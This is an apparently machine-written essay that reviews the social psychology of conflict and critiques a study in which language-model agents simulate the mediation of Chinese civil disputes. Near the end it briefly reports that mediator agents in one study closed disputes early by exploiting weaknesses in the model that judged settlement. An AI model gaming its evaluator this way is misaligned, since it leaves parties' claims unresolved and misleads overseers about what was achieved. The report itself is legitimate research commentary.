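# Testing Social-Psychology Theories of Conflict with Simulated People: Whether Language-Model Agents Can Stand In for Human Participants

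## The theories of conflict and what it takes to test them

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that a researcher has given a role, a situation and usually a memory. The researcher treats the text it produces as speech or action. Researchers now have these agents interact as parties to a dispute, mediators who help the parties settle, or members of rival groups. The researchers then compare the outcome with the predictions of a theory of human conflict, and several teams have reported that the two agree.

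Social psychologists developed these theories from experiments and surveys with people, before language models existed. Each theory describes a causal chain. A situation, such as a broken promise or a contest for a prize, produces a psychological state in people, and that state leads them to act in a certain way. The psychological state is called the intervening variable, and it may be an emotion such as anger, a perception of the other group as an obstacle, or a feeling of belonging together.

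### Moral emotions

Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defined moral emotions as those linked to the welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who feels them. These emotions typically have two features: they can arise from events in which the person has no stake, and they incline the person to help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so indignation at a stranger's mistreatment is a clear case of a moral emotion, but rage over one's own thwarted wishes may hardly qualify.

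The emotions relevant to conflict are anger, contempt and disgust, which people feel when they condemn one another. People feel anger when they believe someone has wronged them or their friends without justification, and they then want to attack, humiliate or otherwise get back at the offender. They feel moral disgust at acts such as betrayal, hypocrisy or cruelty, and want to break off contact with the person responsible. People who feel contempt for someone see that person as morally inferior. They neither attack nor withdraw, but treat the person with less warmth and respect from then on. If two business partners fall out, one would expect an angry partner to demand redress and a disgusted one to refuse to meet.

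Much of the human evidence comes from people's own accounts. In 1898 Stanley Hall collected questionnaires from more than 2,000 people about their experiences of anger. Many described frustration, but even these accounts generally included a judgement that somebody had done something they had no right to do. In a large cross-cultural study by Scherer, participants rated their angry episodes higher on unfairness and immorality than on the obstruction of their goals. Rozin and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese to match emotions to offences. Both groups matched anger with violations of rights and fairness, contempt with breaches of duty or hierarchy, and disgust with violations of physical purity.

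There is less evidence on what people want to do about a wrong, and Haidt found almost no research on contempt apart from studies of facial expressions. Haidt and Sabini showed participants Hollywood film clips of injustice and had them rate alternative endings. Participants were unsatisfied when the victim forgave the offender and grew as a person. They preferred the offender to suffer, to know why, and if possible to suffer in public. Rating a film ending is different from taking revenge, though, and Haidt notes that people often do not do what an emotion inclines them to do. A disputant who does not retaliate is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. To test it, the experimenter has to know whether the disputant was angry.

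### Realistic group conflict

Realistic group conflict theory traces conflict between groups to the relation between their goals. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) expected that when two groups want something only one can have, members of each group will see the other as an obstacle. Dislike, unflattering stereotypes and hostile acts would follow. They expected groups to become friendlier when they faced superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They contrasted this account with theories that trace hostility to frustrated or maladjusted individuals. They thought leadership, norms inside each group and established prejudice also mattered, with weights that changed from one period to another. Integrated threat theory, a later, related theory, adds perceived threats to a group's values and way of life.

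The best-known evidence comes from a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. Of the 24 boys the researchers had planned for, 22 took part, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. They were about 11 or 12 years old, came from stable middle-class Protestant families in the same city, and did not know one another beforehand. The researchers chose similar boys so that class, religion or a troubled home could not explain any later hostility. The observers posed as camp staff, and the boys did not know that anyone was studying how the groups got on.

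The researchers planned to keep two groups apart for a first stage of five or six days and give each a series of tasks that needed everyone's help, such as making a meal when they were hungry. Leaders and rules emerged in both groups, which became the Rattlers and the Eagles. The second stage brought them together in a tournament with prizes for every member of the winning side. The researchers also arranged setbacks that each group would blame on the other. The boys traded insults, raided each other and wanted nothing more to do with the other side. A disguised test of judgement showed the same bias. After a contest to gather beans, the boys estimated from projected images how many each boy had collected. Every image contained the same number of beans, yet they overestimated how many their own side had collected and underestimated the other side's totals.

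The third stage began with simple contact. The groups ate in the same room, watched a film and let off fireworks together, and used these occasions for more hostilities. The researchers then set up problems that took both groups to solve, such as hauling an apparently stalled food truck with a rope. Over a series of such tasks the hostility faded. The share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from 6.4 per cent at the end of the tournament stage to 36.4 per cent at the end of the camp, and the share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers rose from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. Unfavourable ratings fell from 53 to 4.5 per cent of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles, and from 76.9 to 22.6 per cent of the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers.

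These changes are large, but they come from a single pair of groups. No second pair spent the same weeks at camp without the tournament or without the joint tasks, so the effect of changing the goals is hard to separate from the effect of time. Contact alone did not reduce the hostility, which is some evidence that the boys did not merely get used to one another.

A similar experiment that Sherif's team ran in 1953 fits the theory less well, because competition did not lead to hostility. Platow and Hunter (2014) recount in *Necessarily collectivistic* that the boys were good sports and helped the other side until the experimenters faked a raid on a cabin so that the boys would blame the other group. They suggest that these boys had a shared sense of "us" during the contest because they had first mixed freely and made friends. Tyerman and Spencer saw the same friendliness in an independent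 replication in 1983. The 1954 camp left out the opening period of free mixing. Platow and Hunter's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the team's 1949 camp also began with a period when the boys chose their own friends, and Sherif and colleagues report that staged frustrations had the intended effect there.

For *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) went back to the participants, including two former Rattlers who met again in 2013 after 59 years. *Them and Us* (2018), in the Dublin Review of Books, reviews her later book on the experiment, *The Lost Boys*. It concludes that the researchers now appear to have manipulated the experiment to get the results their theory required, though the theory may still be right. That seems fair, because experimenters who adjust a situation until hostility appears learn how to produce hostility but learn less about whether competition caused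 it.

### Common in-group identity

Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues developed the common in-group identity model, in which the intervening variable is people's sense of who counts as "us". People tend to treat members of their own group better than outsiders, and experiments have found this favouritism without any competition, even in minimal groups, which exist only by an arbitrary label. If people come to see two groups as one larger group, they should extend this favouritism to the former outsiders, and bias should fall.

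Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tried this with 360 undergraduates in 60 sessions of six. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January and ranked ten salvaged items by their importance for survival. Each trio also chose a name for itself. The researchers then brought all six students together in one of three ways:

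- In the one-group condition the students sat in alternating seats, invented a joint name and worked out a joint solution. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by beating another group of six, and they heard that they had done so.
- In the two-groups condition the trios sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their names and competed with each other for the lottery.
- In the separate-individuals condition each student sat at a separate table under a nickname and competed against the other five.

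Afterwards the students reported whether the six of them had felt like one group, two groups or separate individuals. This was a manipulation check, a test of whether a treatment changed the state it was meant to change. They also rated one another from 1 to 7 on liking, honesty, cooperativeness and value to the discussion, and chose a leader for a real emergency.

| Condition | Students who felt as intended | Average rating of own trio | Average rating of other trio | Gap | Votes for a leader from own trio |
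|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 71.7% | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 44% |
| Two groups | 80.0% | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Separate individuals | 67.5% | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 65% |

Both new arrangements narrowed the gap in ratings. Students in the one-group condition rated the other trio higher, while those in the separate-individuals condition mainly rated their own trio lower. The researchers had predicted this pattern, and a theory that predicts where a change will occur is easier to prove wrong than one that predicts only less bias. The voting result for separate individuals did not fit the pattern. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale, among students who had just met, is also not comparable to the hostility of the Robbers Cave tournament.

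Gaertner and colleagues also compared students within the one-group condition, who had all received the same treatment. Students who felt more strongly that the six were one group tended to show less bias (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate the other trio higher (0.25). Both correlations are weak, and the causation could be reversed, since liking the other trio might make a student feel more strongly that the six were one group.

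### When two theories predict the same result

Gaertner and colleagues themselves raised a difficulty with this experiment. Students in the one-group condition cooperated for a prize, while those in the two-groups condition competed for one, so Sherif's theory predicts less bias in the one-group condition whatever the students feel about group boundaries. In reply, they pointed to an earlier experiment by Gaertner and Dovidio in which all the groups cooperated and only the seating varied. Students in alternating seats felt more like one group and showed less bias in choosing a leader. Bias in liking showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Gaertner and colleagues also cited other studies in which cooperating groups were as biased as competing ones.

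The same ambiguity affects Robbers Cave. Sherif's team credited the reconciliation to goals that neither group could reach alone. A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong says the boys reconciled because they came to see both groups as one large "we", which is the explanation the common in-group identity model would give. The hostility during the tournament also has a second possible explanation. The researchers had arranged for each group to blame the other for its setbacks, and according to Haidt, people typically feel anger and want revenge when someone else unjustly causes them a setback.

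An outcome cannot help us choose between two theories that give it the same probability. Suppose each theory gives a probability of 0.9 that joint tasks will reduce hostility, and hostility does fall. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by the ratio of those probabilities. That ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds do not change. Now suppose the researcher also measures whether people began to feel like one group before hostility fell, and the first theory gives this a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. If the feeling does come first, the odds of the first theory against the second triple.

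A test of any of these theories therefore has to measure the intervening variable or, better, manipulate it. Measurement can show that the variable changed when the theory predicts it should, and that people in whom it changed more also showed larger differences in behaviour, but not whether the change caused the behaviour. Manipulation tests causation by changing the variable while holding the rest of the situation fixed, as the seating experiment tried to do. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, hypothesised that cooperation reduces bias because it leads members of two groups to see themselves as one. If that is right, Sherif identified a situation that reduces bias, and the later model identifies the intervening variable through which it works.

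### How a language-model agent works

Simulations take these chains from human research and replace the people with agents. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) distinguishes between language models used in social science as respondents, which answer survey questions in the voice of a described person, and as agents, which take part in a simulation over time, often with added routines for memory, planning and reflection. Simulations of conflict mostly need agents.

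The underlying model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.4, is the language model that produces the agent's words. Given a text, it repeatedly calculates which word fragments are likely to come next, and a sampling procedure picks one of them. The same text can therefore lead to different replies on different runs.

To simulate a quarrel between a tenant and a landlord over a deposit, the researcher writes a role prompt for each side. The tenant's role might be someone who has lived in the flat for three years, left it clean and needs the money. An ordinary computer program runs the conversation. It sends the tenant's prompt to the underlying model, stores the reply, adds it to the landlord's prompt, and sends that to the model for the landlord's answer. It continues until the two settle or reach a turn limit. The memory may be just the transcript so far. In longer simulations, the program keeps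 a file of past events and adds the relevant ones to later prompts, along with any summaries or plans it has had the model write.

The model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, stay fixed throughout. If the tenant's lines are harsher in the tenth turn than in the first, the difference comes from the text accumulated in the prompt and from chance in the sampling. When one model writes both sides' lines, the landlord and tenant, unlike two human opponents, are the same system given two prompts.

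### Construct, internal and external validity

Psychologists judge an experiment by several kinds of validity, and a study can be strong in one and weak in another.

Construct validity is the degree to which a treatment or measure captures the concept it is named after. A researcher might measure anger in a dispute by counting hostile words, but a calm negotiator can use hostile words as a tactic and a furious one may go quiet, so the count may not track anger. Agents add a more basic problem. If the role prompt describes the tenant as furious and the tenant-agent then writes that it is furious, the measure only reflects the instruction. It is not evidence that anything in the system works as anger does in a person, responding to a perceived wrong and changing what the person does next.

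Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference in outcome. After the experimenters at the 1953 camp faked a raid, nobody could attribute later hostility to the competition alone. Simulation has an advantage because a researcher can run the same quarrel a thousand times with one sentence changed, while Sherif's team could not realistically repeat the camp with the same boys. The advantage shrinks if the changed sentence alters several things at once, or if the experiment appeared in the model's training texts and the model reproduces that account (training leakage).

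External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and times. Robbers Cave studied boys with similar backgrounds and no shared past, over three weeks. It did not test whether joint tasks would reconcile adults whose communities have fought for generations, and Sherif and colleagues thought that established prejudice would matter more in settled societies. A simulation meant to inform us about people has to generalize further, from text to human conduct. Variety is one measurable sign of the gap between the two. In earlier studies that Madden reviews, a model's repeated answers varied less than real people's answers do.

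### Claims about agents and claims about people

Researchers can use the same simulation for two different kinds of study. In one, the agents themselves are the subject, so it does not matter whether they resemble people. For example, a company that plans to let AI agents bargain with its suppliers may want to know whether the agents become hostile when supplies run short. Answering that question takes many runs and several wordings of the prompt, as well as more than one model if the claim is meant to apply beyond the model in use.

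If the inquiry is about people, the agents are simulated participants, stand-ins for human subjects, and somebody has to show that they respond to a change of situation as people would. Madden argues that a model's output reflects what is plausible given its prompt and is not a draw from any human population. She reviews tests by Falck and colleagues on several models that are old by now, among them GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, in which the models generated data points and added them to their own prompts. A coherent forecaster who has seen *n* cases should give the same probabilities for the next unseen case as for one much further on:

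p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k ≥ 1.

The models' predictions drifted, so a researcher who generates 200 simulated participants one after another in the same prompt may get a 200th who differs from the 20th only because of their order. Madden recommends independent draws, comparison with human data under a preregistered plan, and separate checks for each subgroup.

She does not conclude that simulated participants are useless. Matching patterns in text may be enough to forecast behaviour that is common and well documented, and such a forecast could help a researcher decide which experiment to run with people. It would not test the theory, however, because a model could predict that joint tasks reduce hostility from the many descriptions of such episodes, without anything in it corresponding to a sense of common identity. A researcher can use simulation records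 alone to report that agents running on GPT-5.4 grew more hostile when jobs became scarce, but needs measurements of what people perceived and did when jobs were scarce to say that they also grew more hostile and that perceived competition was the reason.

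## Simulated mediation of 330 Chinese civil disputes

AgentMediation is a program in which language-model agents act out the mediation of civil disputes. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to generate more than 14,000 mediations from 330 disputes in a Chinese court database. Real mediations are usually confidential, and many features of a dispute vary at once, so the researchers wanted to be able to see everything and change one feature at a time. They report results that agree with the theories of moral emotions, realistic group conflict and common in-group identity, as well as two other patterns known from research on people, group polarization and surface-level consensus. The study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in March 2026.

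### Where the disputes came from

The Supreme People's Court of China opened its Dispute Resolution Case Database to the public in January 2025, after working on it with 16 other authorities since May 2024. The database then held 246 cases on matters such as family law, traffic, employment, healthcare and real estate, according to China Daily's *SPC launches new online platform for dispute resolution* (2025). Each entry summarizes the dispute, how the parties resolved it and which laws applied, but omits what anyone said during the mediation.

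China Justice Observer's *SPC Launches Diversified Dispute Resolution Case Database* (2025) describes these as typical cases that people settled through mediation, arbitration and similar means, and that the court offers as guidance to the public. "Typical" here means something like exemplary. Supreme People's Court Monitor, a website that follows the court, reports that the court's president likes to convey judicial policy through typical cases. The cases are therefore not a random sample. They all ended in a settlement, which makes them an odd starting point for studying why mediation fails.

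Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the parties, facts, points of contention and legal provisions from each entry, and checked the results by hand. Each dispute has two to six parties, and the briefs average 160 Chinese characters. The facts come from each entry's account of how the dispute was resolved. In one case, Sun had agreed in 2009 to transfer the right to use a government-managed flat to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. The transfer stalled, the local government ended such transfers in 2023, and Sun sued to get the flat back. The real mediators inspected the flat, researched the prices of similar ones and proposed a refund based on 20,000 yuan per square metre, which both sides accepted. The simulated mediator receives the inspection and price research as established facts, so it starts with the results of inquiries that had already led to a settlement. Chen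 and colleagues report no comparison between the simulated settlements and the real ones.

### The five stages of a simulated mediation

The program follows a five-stage process adapted from a Harvard handbook on dispute resolution. Chen and colleagues print one example in full, which involves three villagers. Jian, a crop farmer, was looking after Zhang's sheep in return for help with planting. The sheep ate corn lying outside the shed of a neighbour, Jiang, and 34 of them died, a loss of about 50,000 yuan.

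In the preliminary stage, the program gives all the agents the brief. In the statement stage, the mediator introduces himself and the parties present their claims. Zhang demands the full 50,000 yuan, while Jian offers at most 10,000 and Jiang 1,000. In the option generation stage, the mediator receives the facts and writes a first proposal, suggesting that Jian pay half of the loss, Jiang pay 30 per cent and Zhang bear the rest. The parties then bargain, replying in turn while the mediator suggests compromises, until they agree, clearly disagree or reach the limit on rounds. In the closure stage, the mediator writes a final proposal that Jian pay 23,500 yuan and Jiang 6,500, leaving Zhang with a loss of 20,000.

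Each line of the dialogue is believable, but the figures are inconsistent. During the bargaining, Zhang offers to bear 15 per cent of the loss while accepting payments from the others that would leave him with about 40 per cent. None of the agents points this out, though a sheep farmer with real money at stake probably would.

The default setting has one mediator, parties with no assigned way of behaving, and at most five rounds of bargaining. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, plays all the roles in the main runs. The researchers set its temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word fragment at each step, so rerunning a dispute should give much the same dialogue. The 14,000 mediations include an average of about 42 versions of each dispute, so they hold much less independent information than 14,000 separate disputes would.

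### The four outcome measures

Chen and colleagues use four measures of how a mediation went:

- Success rate is the share of mediations in which every party accepts the final proposal. Each agent chooses between accepting, rejecting and remaining undecided.
- Satisfaction is each party's own rating of the result, from very low to very high.
- Consensus is a rating of how far the parties have come to agree on the main issues.
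- Litigation risk is a rating of how likely the dispute is to escalate and end up in court.

Each of the three ratings has five levels, scored from 0 to 4. The published score is the average level multiplied by 25, so a score of 50 corresponds to an average rating of "medium".

To measure consensus and litigation risk, the program gives the finished dialogue to a language model, which returns a level and a short reason for each. Chen and colleagues call these two measures objective and the other two subjective, but a language model produces all four. In the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 plays the disputants, writes the mediator's proposals and rates the result.

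### Comparisons with legal experts

To test the simulation's realism, the researchers compared it with the work of legal experts in two ways. Both comparisons used the default setting, so neither tested how the agents respond when a dispute has a different cause or when they are told to behave in a certain way.

In the first comparison, three experts each wrote the next line of 50 unfinished dialogues, for the mediator in 28 and for a disputant in 22. The agents also wrote a next line for each dialogue. Two scores measured similarity in meaning: BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, and a rating between 0 and 1 by GPT-4o. Against whichever expert's line was closest, DeepSeek-V3's lines scored 0.715 on BERTScore and 0.794 on GPT-4o's rating. The closest pair of experts scored 0.69 and 0.76 against each other.

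The agents' lines were thus about as similar to an expert's as two experts' lines were to each other. However, BERTScore is a weak test, since even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored 0.687, about the experts' level. GPT-4o's rating separated the models better and gave Qwen3-0.6B 0.682. The experts are also a problematic comparison group, because they had passed China's national legal qualification examination and had to imagine what disputants would say. A close match therefore shows only that an agent's lines resemble what an expert imagined.

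The second comparison used 20 whole cases. Because the database has no dialogues, legal experts reconstructed how each mediation might have gone. Three experts then compared each reconstruction with a simulated version on 18 aspects, and the majority view counted. On 13 of the aspects, at least 85 per cent of the cases were ties. The experts preferred the simulation's preliminary solution in 10 cases and the reconstruction's in 2. They preferred the simulated parties' communication in 10 cases and the reconstructed parties' in 1, and more often thought that the simulated parties avoided offensive behaviour. They preferred the reconstructed mediator's awareness of fairness in 5 cases and the simulated mediator's in 2.

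Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations are indistinguishable from real mediation on most aspects. That goes too far, because the comparison included no real mediation. Several of the aspects are formalities that any competent script would include, such as the mediator introducing himself and giving everyone a turn. Others reward good conduct, so simulated disputants could score well on them by being unrealistically polite.

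Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ProMediConv* from a closer record of human mediation, 972 cases in 15 published books that preserve what the parties said. But they too used a language model to turn the text into orderly dialogues. They criticize earlier datasets, including Chen and colleagues', as small and unlike authentic mediation.

The researchers also had nine experts, three for each measure, rate 50 simulated cases to check the model's ratings. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. If two raters agree in a share *p* of cases and would agree in a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

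| Measure | Experts with one another | DeepSeek-V3 with the experts' majority | DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.409 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.853 |
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.679 |

DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable replacement for an expert reader in rating consensus and litigation risk. The satisfaction ratings are harder to defend because the experts disagreed with one another about satisfaction and were judging from a text how satisfied an agent was. The two models agreed with each other on consensus far more than either agreed with people, which suggests that they interpret the texts in similar ways. Checking one model's ratings against another's would therefore make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

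The rating method also affects how closely a model's ratings match those of experts. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for language models as mediators, compared two methods on 1,844 pieces of dialogue that experts had rated. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.37 when a model rated every topic of the dispute at every turn, and 0.82 when it updated its rating of a topic only at turns that dealt with that topic.

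### Adding a cause to the dispute

The three theories of conflict become relevant when Chen and colleagues vary the cause of a dispute. They sorted causes into five broad categories with 29 subcategories. They started from a law firm's list and extended it while GPT-4o classified 1,080 Chinese court cases, many of which had several causes. Legal experts then revised the resulting categories.

To study a cause, the researchers have DeepSeek-V3 choose the subcategory that best fits the dispute and rewrite the brief to add or strengthen it. For "behavioural misconduct" in the sheep case, for example, the model might add that Jian had lied about his experience with animals. The agents then mediate the altered dispute. The results below come from the published version by Chen and colleagues.

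| Added cause | Theory said to explain the result | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | No theory named | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| External factors | Common in-group identity | 68% | 43.60** | 56.75* | 39.75 |
| Legal issue | Common in-group identity | 61% | 39.21 | 57.00* | 36.00** |
| Information conflict | No theory named | 53% | 37.55 | 51.00 | 45.00 |
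| Resource conflict | Realistic group conflict | 47% | 37.23 | 49.50 | 51.00 |
| Behavioural misconduct | Moral emotions | 36% | 31.18** | 45.25 | 53.00* |

One asterisk marks a difference from information conflict that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and two asterisks mark significance at the 1 per cent level. Chen and colleagues do not mark differences from the default. They apparently did not test success rates, since none has an asterisk, even where rates elsewhere in the study differ as widely as 29 and 95 per cent.

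Each condition also seems to have included only about 100 mediations, not 330. With *n* mediations and one rating for each, a consensus score can only move in steps of 25/*n*. Nearly all the published scores for consensus and litigation risk are multiples of 0.25, which fits 100 mediations per condition. With 330, the steps would be smaller than 0.08. At 100 per condition, the 6-point difference in success between resource and information conflict has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The choice of disputes also affects the results. In another sample of 100 run under the default setting, the success rate was 92 per cent instead of 82.

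#### Misconduct and moral emotions

Chen and colleagues argue that misconduct such as deception provokes moral emotions, which make compromise harder. Consistent with this, misconduct had the worst results on all four measures, and it differed significantly from information conflict in satisfaction and litigation risk.

However, the study did not measure emotion. No rater looked for anger in the dialogues and no agent reported it, so there are no data on anger, the theory's intervening variable. Misconduct also gives a calm person reasons not to settle. Someone whose opponent has lied may have a stronger case in court and will have less trust in a promise to pay over six months. The agents could have learned this reasoning from legal texts. If they did write angrily, part of the result would come from tone, because the litigation-risk scale counts confrontational language as a sign of escalation.

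Yun and colleagues gave disputant agents a setting for emotional reactivity, then had people read pairs of conversations and pick the more reactive side. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the readers' choice matched the setting in 87.2 per cent of cases. This is a manipulation check, at least for emotion shown in text. When both parties were highly reactive, all eight mediator models they tested did worse.

#### Scarce resources and realistic group conflict

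The result for resource conflict is weaker. Satisfaction was 0.32 points lower than in information conflict, consensus was 1.5 points lower, and litigation risk was 6 points higher, but none of these differences is marked as significant. If misunderstandings are about as damaging as competition for resources, the results do not particularly support a theory about competition.

The comparison with the default does not help much either, since the default disputes already involved competition over money or property. Zhang, Jian and Jiang were arguing about who should pay for the sheep before anyone added a cause. The model adds more text about scarcity to a dispute that is often already zero-sum.

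Realistic group conflict theory is also about groups, such as the two teams of boys at Robbers Cave. A party in AgentMediation may be an institution or a group, but the program represents it as a single speaker, and in both cases above the parties are individuals. A party therefore has no fellow members to feel loyal to and no outsiders to stereotype. Two neighbours who want the same strip of land are in conflict over resources, but we can predict that conflict without a theory of groups.

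#### External threats and common in-group identity

Adding an external factor, such as a natural disaster or a change in policy, lowered consensus from 70.96 to 56.75 and success from 82 to 68 per cent. Chen and colleagues argue that such events are a common threat that blurs the boundary between the parties and encourages cooperation, citing the high consensus scores for external factors and legal issues. Those scores are high only compared with the scores for the other added causes. If the threat had united the parties, we would expect them to agree more often than they did without it.

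Comparing disputes with different added causes could be fairer than comparing them with disputes that have none, because any new complication may make a dispute harder to settle. But the complications must then be equally serious apart from the feature of interest, and the researchers report no check on that. For example, a two-week delay caused by a storm is easier to settle than a forged signature for many reasons besides that feature.

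Legal issues fit the shared-identity explanation poorly. An unclear rule does not threaten both parties from outside, and they may well hope to benefit from opposite readings of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the parties see such a problem as procedural instead of personal. That is plausible, but it relies on blame rather than shared identity. Gaertner and colleagues asked their students whether they felt like one group, but nobody asked the agents this question.

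Blame could explain the whole order of the results. No party to a dispute is responsible for a flood or an ambiguous law, the parties share responsibility for a misunderstanding, and misconduct is somebody's fault. A model that had learned only that people settle less readily when they have someone to blame could produce much the same table, without representing group boundaries or competition between groups.

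### Instructions to compete or accommodate

In another set of runs, Chen and colleagues left the disputes alone and gave the disputants one of five styles from the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument. Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann developed this questionnaire in the early 1970s, according to The Myers-Briggs Company's *History and Validity of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*. Respondents choose between pairs of statements that the two men had matched so that neither sounded more admirable. The styles combine assertiveness, which is how hard a person pursues their own concerns, with cooperativeness, which is how far they try to satisfy the other side's:

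- Competing is assertive and uncooperative.
- Collaborating is both assertive and cooperative, and aims for a solution that satisfies everyone.
- Compromising is moderate in both respects.
- Avoiding is neither, and means withdrawing from the conflict.
- Accommodating is cooperative and unassertive, and puts the other side's interests first.

Either one randomly chosen party received the style or all of them did.

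| Style | Success, one party | Success, all parties | Satisfaction, all parties | Consensus, all parties | Litigation risk, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 82% | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
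| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |

These trends match theoretical expectations, as Chen and colleagues say, but the study's design made that almost unavoidable. In Kilmann Diagnostics' *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*, Kilmann recalls that he and Thomas set out to measure how people handle conflict. AgentMediation uses the same categories to instruct agents to show the behaviour that the study then reports. Agents told to put their own interests first did so and rarely reached agreement. The result is a useful check that the model follows instructions.

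#### Group polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after discussing a subject together. Chen and colleagues see it in the difference between the one-party and all-party runs. When all the parties competed instead of one, the success rate fell from 29 to 11 per cent and litigation risk rose from 40.50 to 64.00. When all of them collaborated, the results improved slightly.

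A test of polarization would measure opinions before and after a discussion among people who agree. Here the parties were opponents, and what changed was the number of agents with the instruction. Simple multiplication can account for the drop in success. Suppose that there are two parties who decide independently, and that a party without a style accepts with probability *a* and a competing party with probability *c*. The default success rate gives *a*² = 0.82, and the runs with one competing party give *ac* = 0.29. It follows that

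*c*² = (*ac*)²/*a*² = 0.29²/0.82 ≈ 0.10.

We would therefore expect 10 per cent success with two competing parties, and the simulation had 11 per cent. The same calculation for avoiding gives 36 per cent, and the simulation had 37 per cent. The model is rough because some disputes had more than two parties and the parties' decisions surely affected one another. Still, it reproduces the supposed polarization without anyone becoming more extreme.

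The calculation is less accurate for GLM-4-Plus, a second underlying model that Chen and colleagues tried. It predicts 25 per cent for competing and 67 per cent for avoiding, but the observed rates were 18 and 45 per cent. Two difficult agents may have made each other worse in those runs, or the disputes with more parties may have lowered the rates. Such polarization should also have made accommodating agents more agreeable, but success with them fell from 79 to 75 per cent when all the parties accommodated.

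#### Surface-level consensus

Surface-level consensus means people agree outwardly while remaining dissatisfied. Chen and colleagues infer it from the runs in which all parties accommodated, where consensus was 75.50 and satisfaction only 53.35. But satisfaction was well below consensus in every condition except all-party competing. The gap was 22 points for accommodating, 17 for compromising and 16 in the default setting, so accommodating widened it by only about 6 points over the default. In a further sample of 100 disputes, the difference between conditions was larger, with gaps of 28 points for accommodating and 12 for compromising.

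The wording of the satisfaction scale makes this result easy to get. The researchers define "low" satisfaction partly by the statement "I outwardly accepted the result, but feel unsatisfied or regretful inside," and they also mention cooperating mostly to avoid conflict. An agent instructed to put others first will write a dialogue full of concessions. The rating prompt then includes both that dialogue and a description of people who concede too much, so an agent that picks "low" may simply be matching one text to the other. Asking for the agent's "genuine internal feeling" does not give the researchers access to one.

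Superficial agreements can also arise when a mediator ends the dialogue too early. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, mediator agents sometimes did this with an agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. The researchers call this short-cut resolution and attribute it to mediators exploiting weaknesses in the model that decides whether a dispute is settled, so it can happen even if the disputants suppress nothing.

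### The second model and other checks

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs on conflict styles with GLM-4-Plus to check whether their findings were peculiar to DeepSeek-V3. They found the same broad pattern, with competing far behind and compromising and collaborating near the top. This is good evidence that the effect of the instructions is not limited to one model. The evidence for surface-level consensus was weaker, because accommodating agents were slightly more satisfied than agents with no style (68.01 against 66.87). They did not repeat the runs on dispute causes, so all the results about the three theories of conflict come from DeepSeek-V3.

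They also removed stages of the mediation one at a time, using 100 disputes. The success rate fell from 92 per cent to 87 without the opening statements, to 84 without option generation and to 61 without closure. Allowing more rounds of bargaining made little difference. These runs show that the stages help the agents to agree, but they do not test why misconduct or scarcity makes agreement harder.

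In the most relevant check, agents can keep or change their style after each turn, based on the state of the dialogue and their opponent's behaviour. With DeepSeek-V3, the success rate rose from 36 to 85 per cent among avoiding agents, but only from 8 to 9 per cent among competing agents. With GLM-4-Plus, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent among avoiding agents and from 18 to 44 per cent among competing agents. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the program can simulate people who adapt. The results also mean that the answer to a basic question about conflict, whether stubborn opponents eventually give way, depends on which company's model simulates them.

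The ratings also vary between similar runs. The main results and the follow-up on 100 disputes both include runs in which all the parties compete, using the same underlying model. The success rates are similar, at 11 and 8 per cent, but consensus falls from 33.00 to 3.00, satisfaction falls from 35.00 to 14.87, and litigation risk rises from 64.00 to 89.50. A misprint could explain the gap in consensus, but the other two scores also worsened, and avoiding agents show a similar drop in consensus, from 60.75 to 30.00, with almost no change in success. Something about the rating may have changed between the two sets of runs. Shifts this large make differences of 5 or 10 points between dispute causes less convincing.

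### Results that hold for the agents

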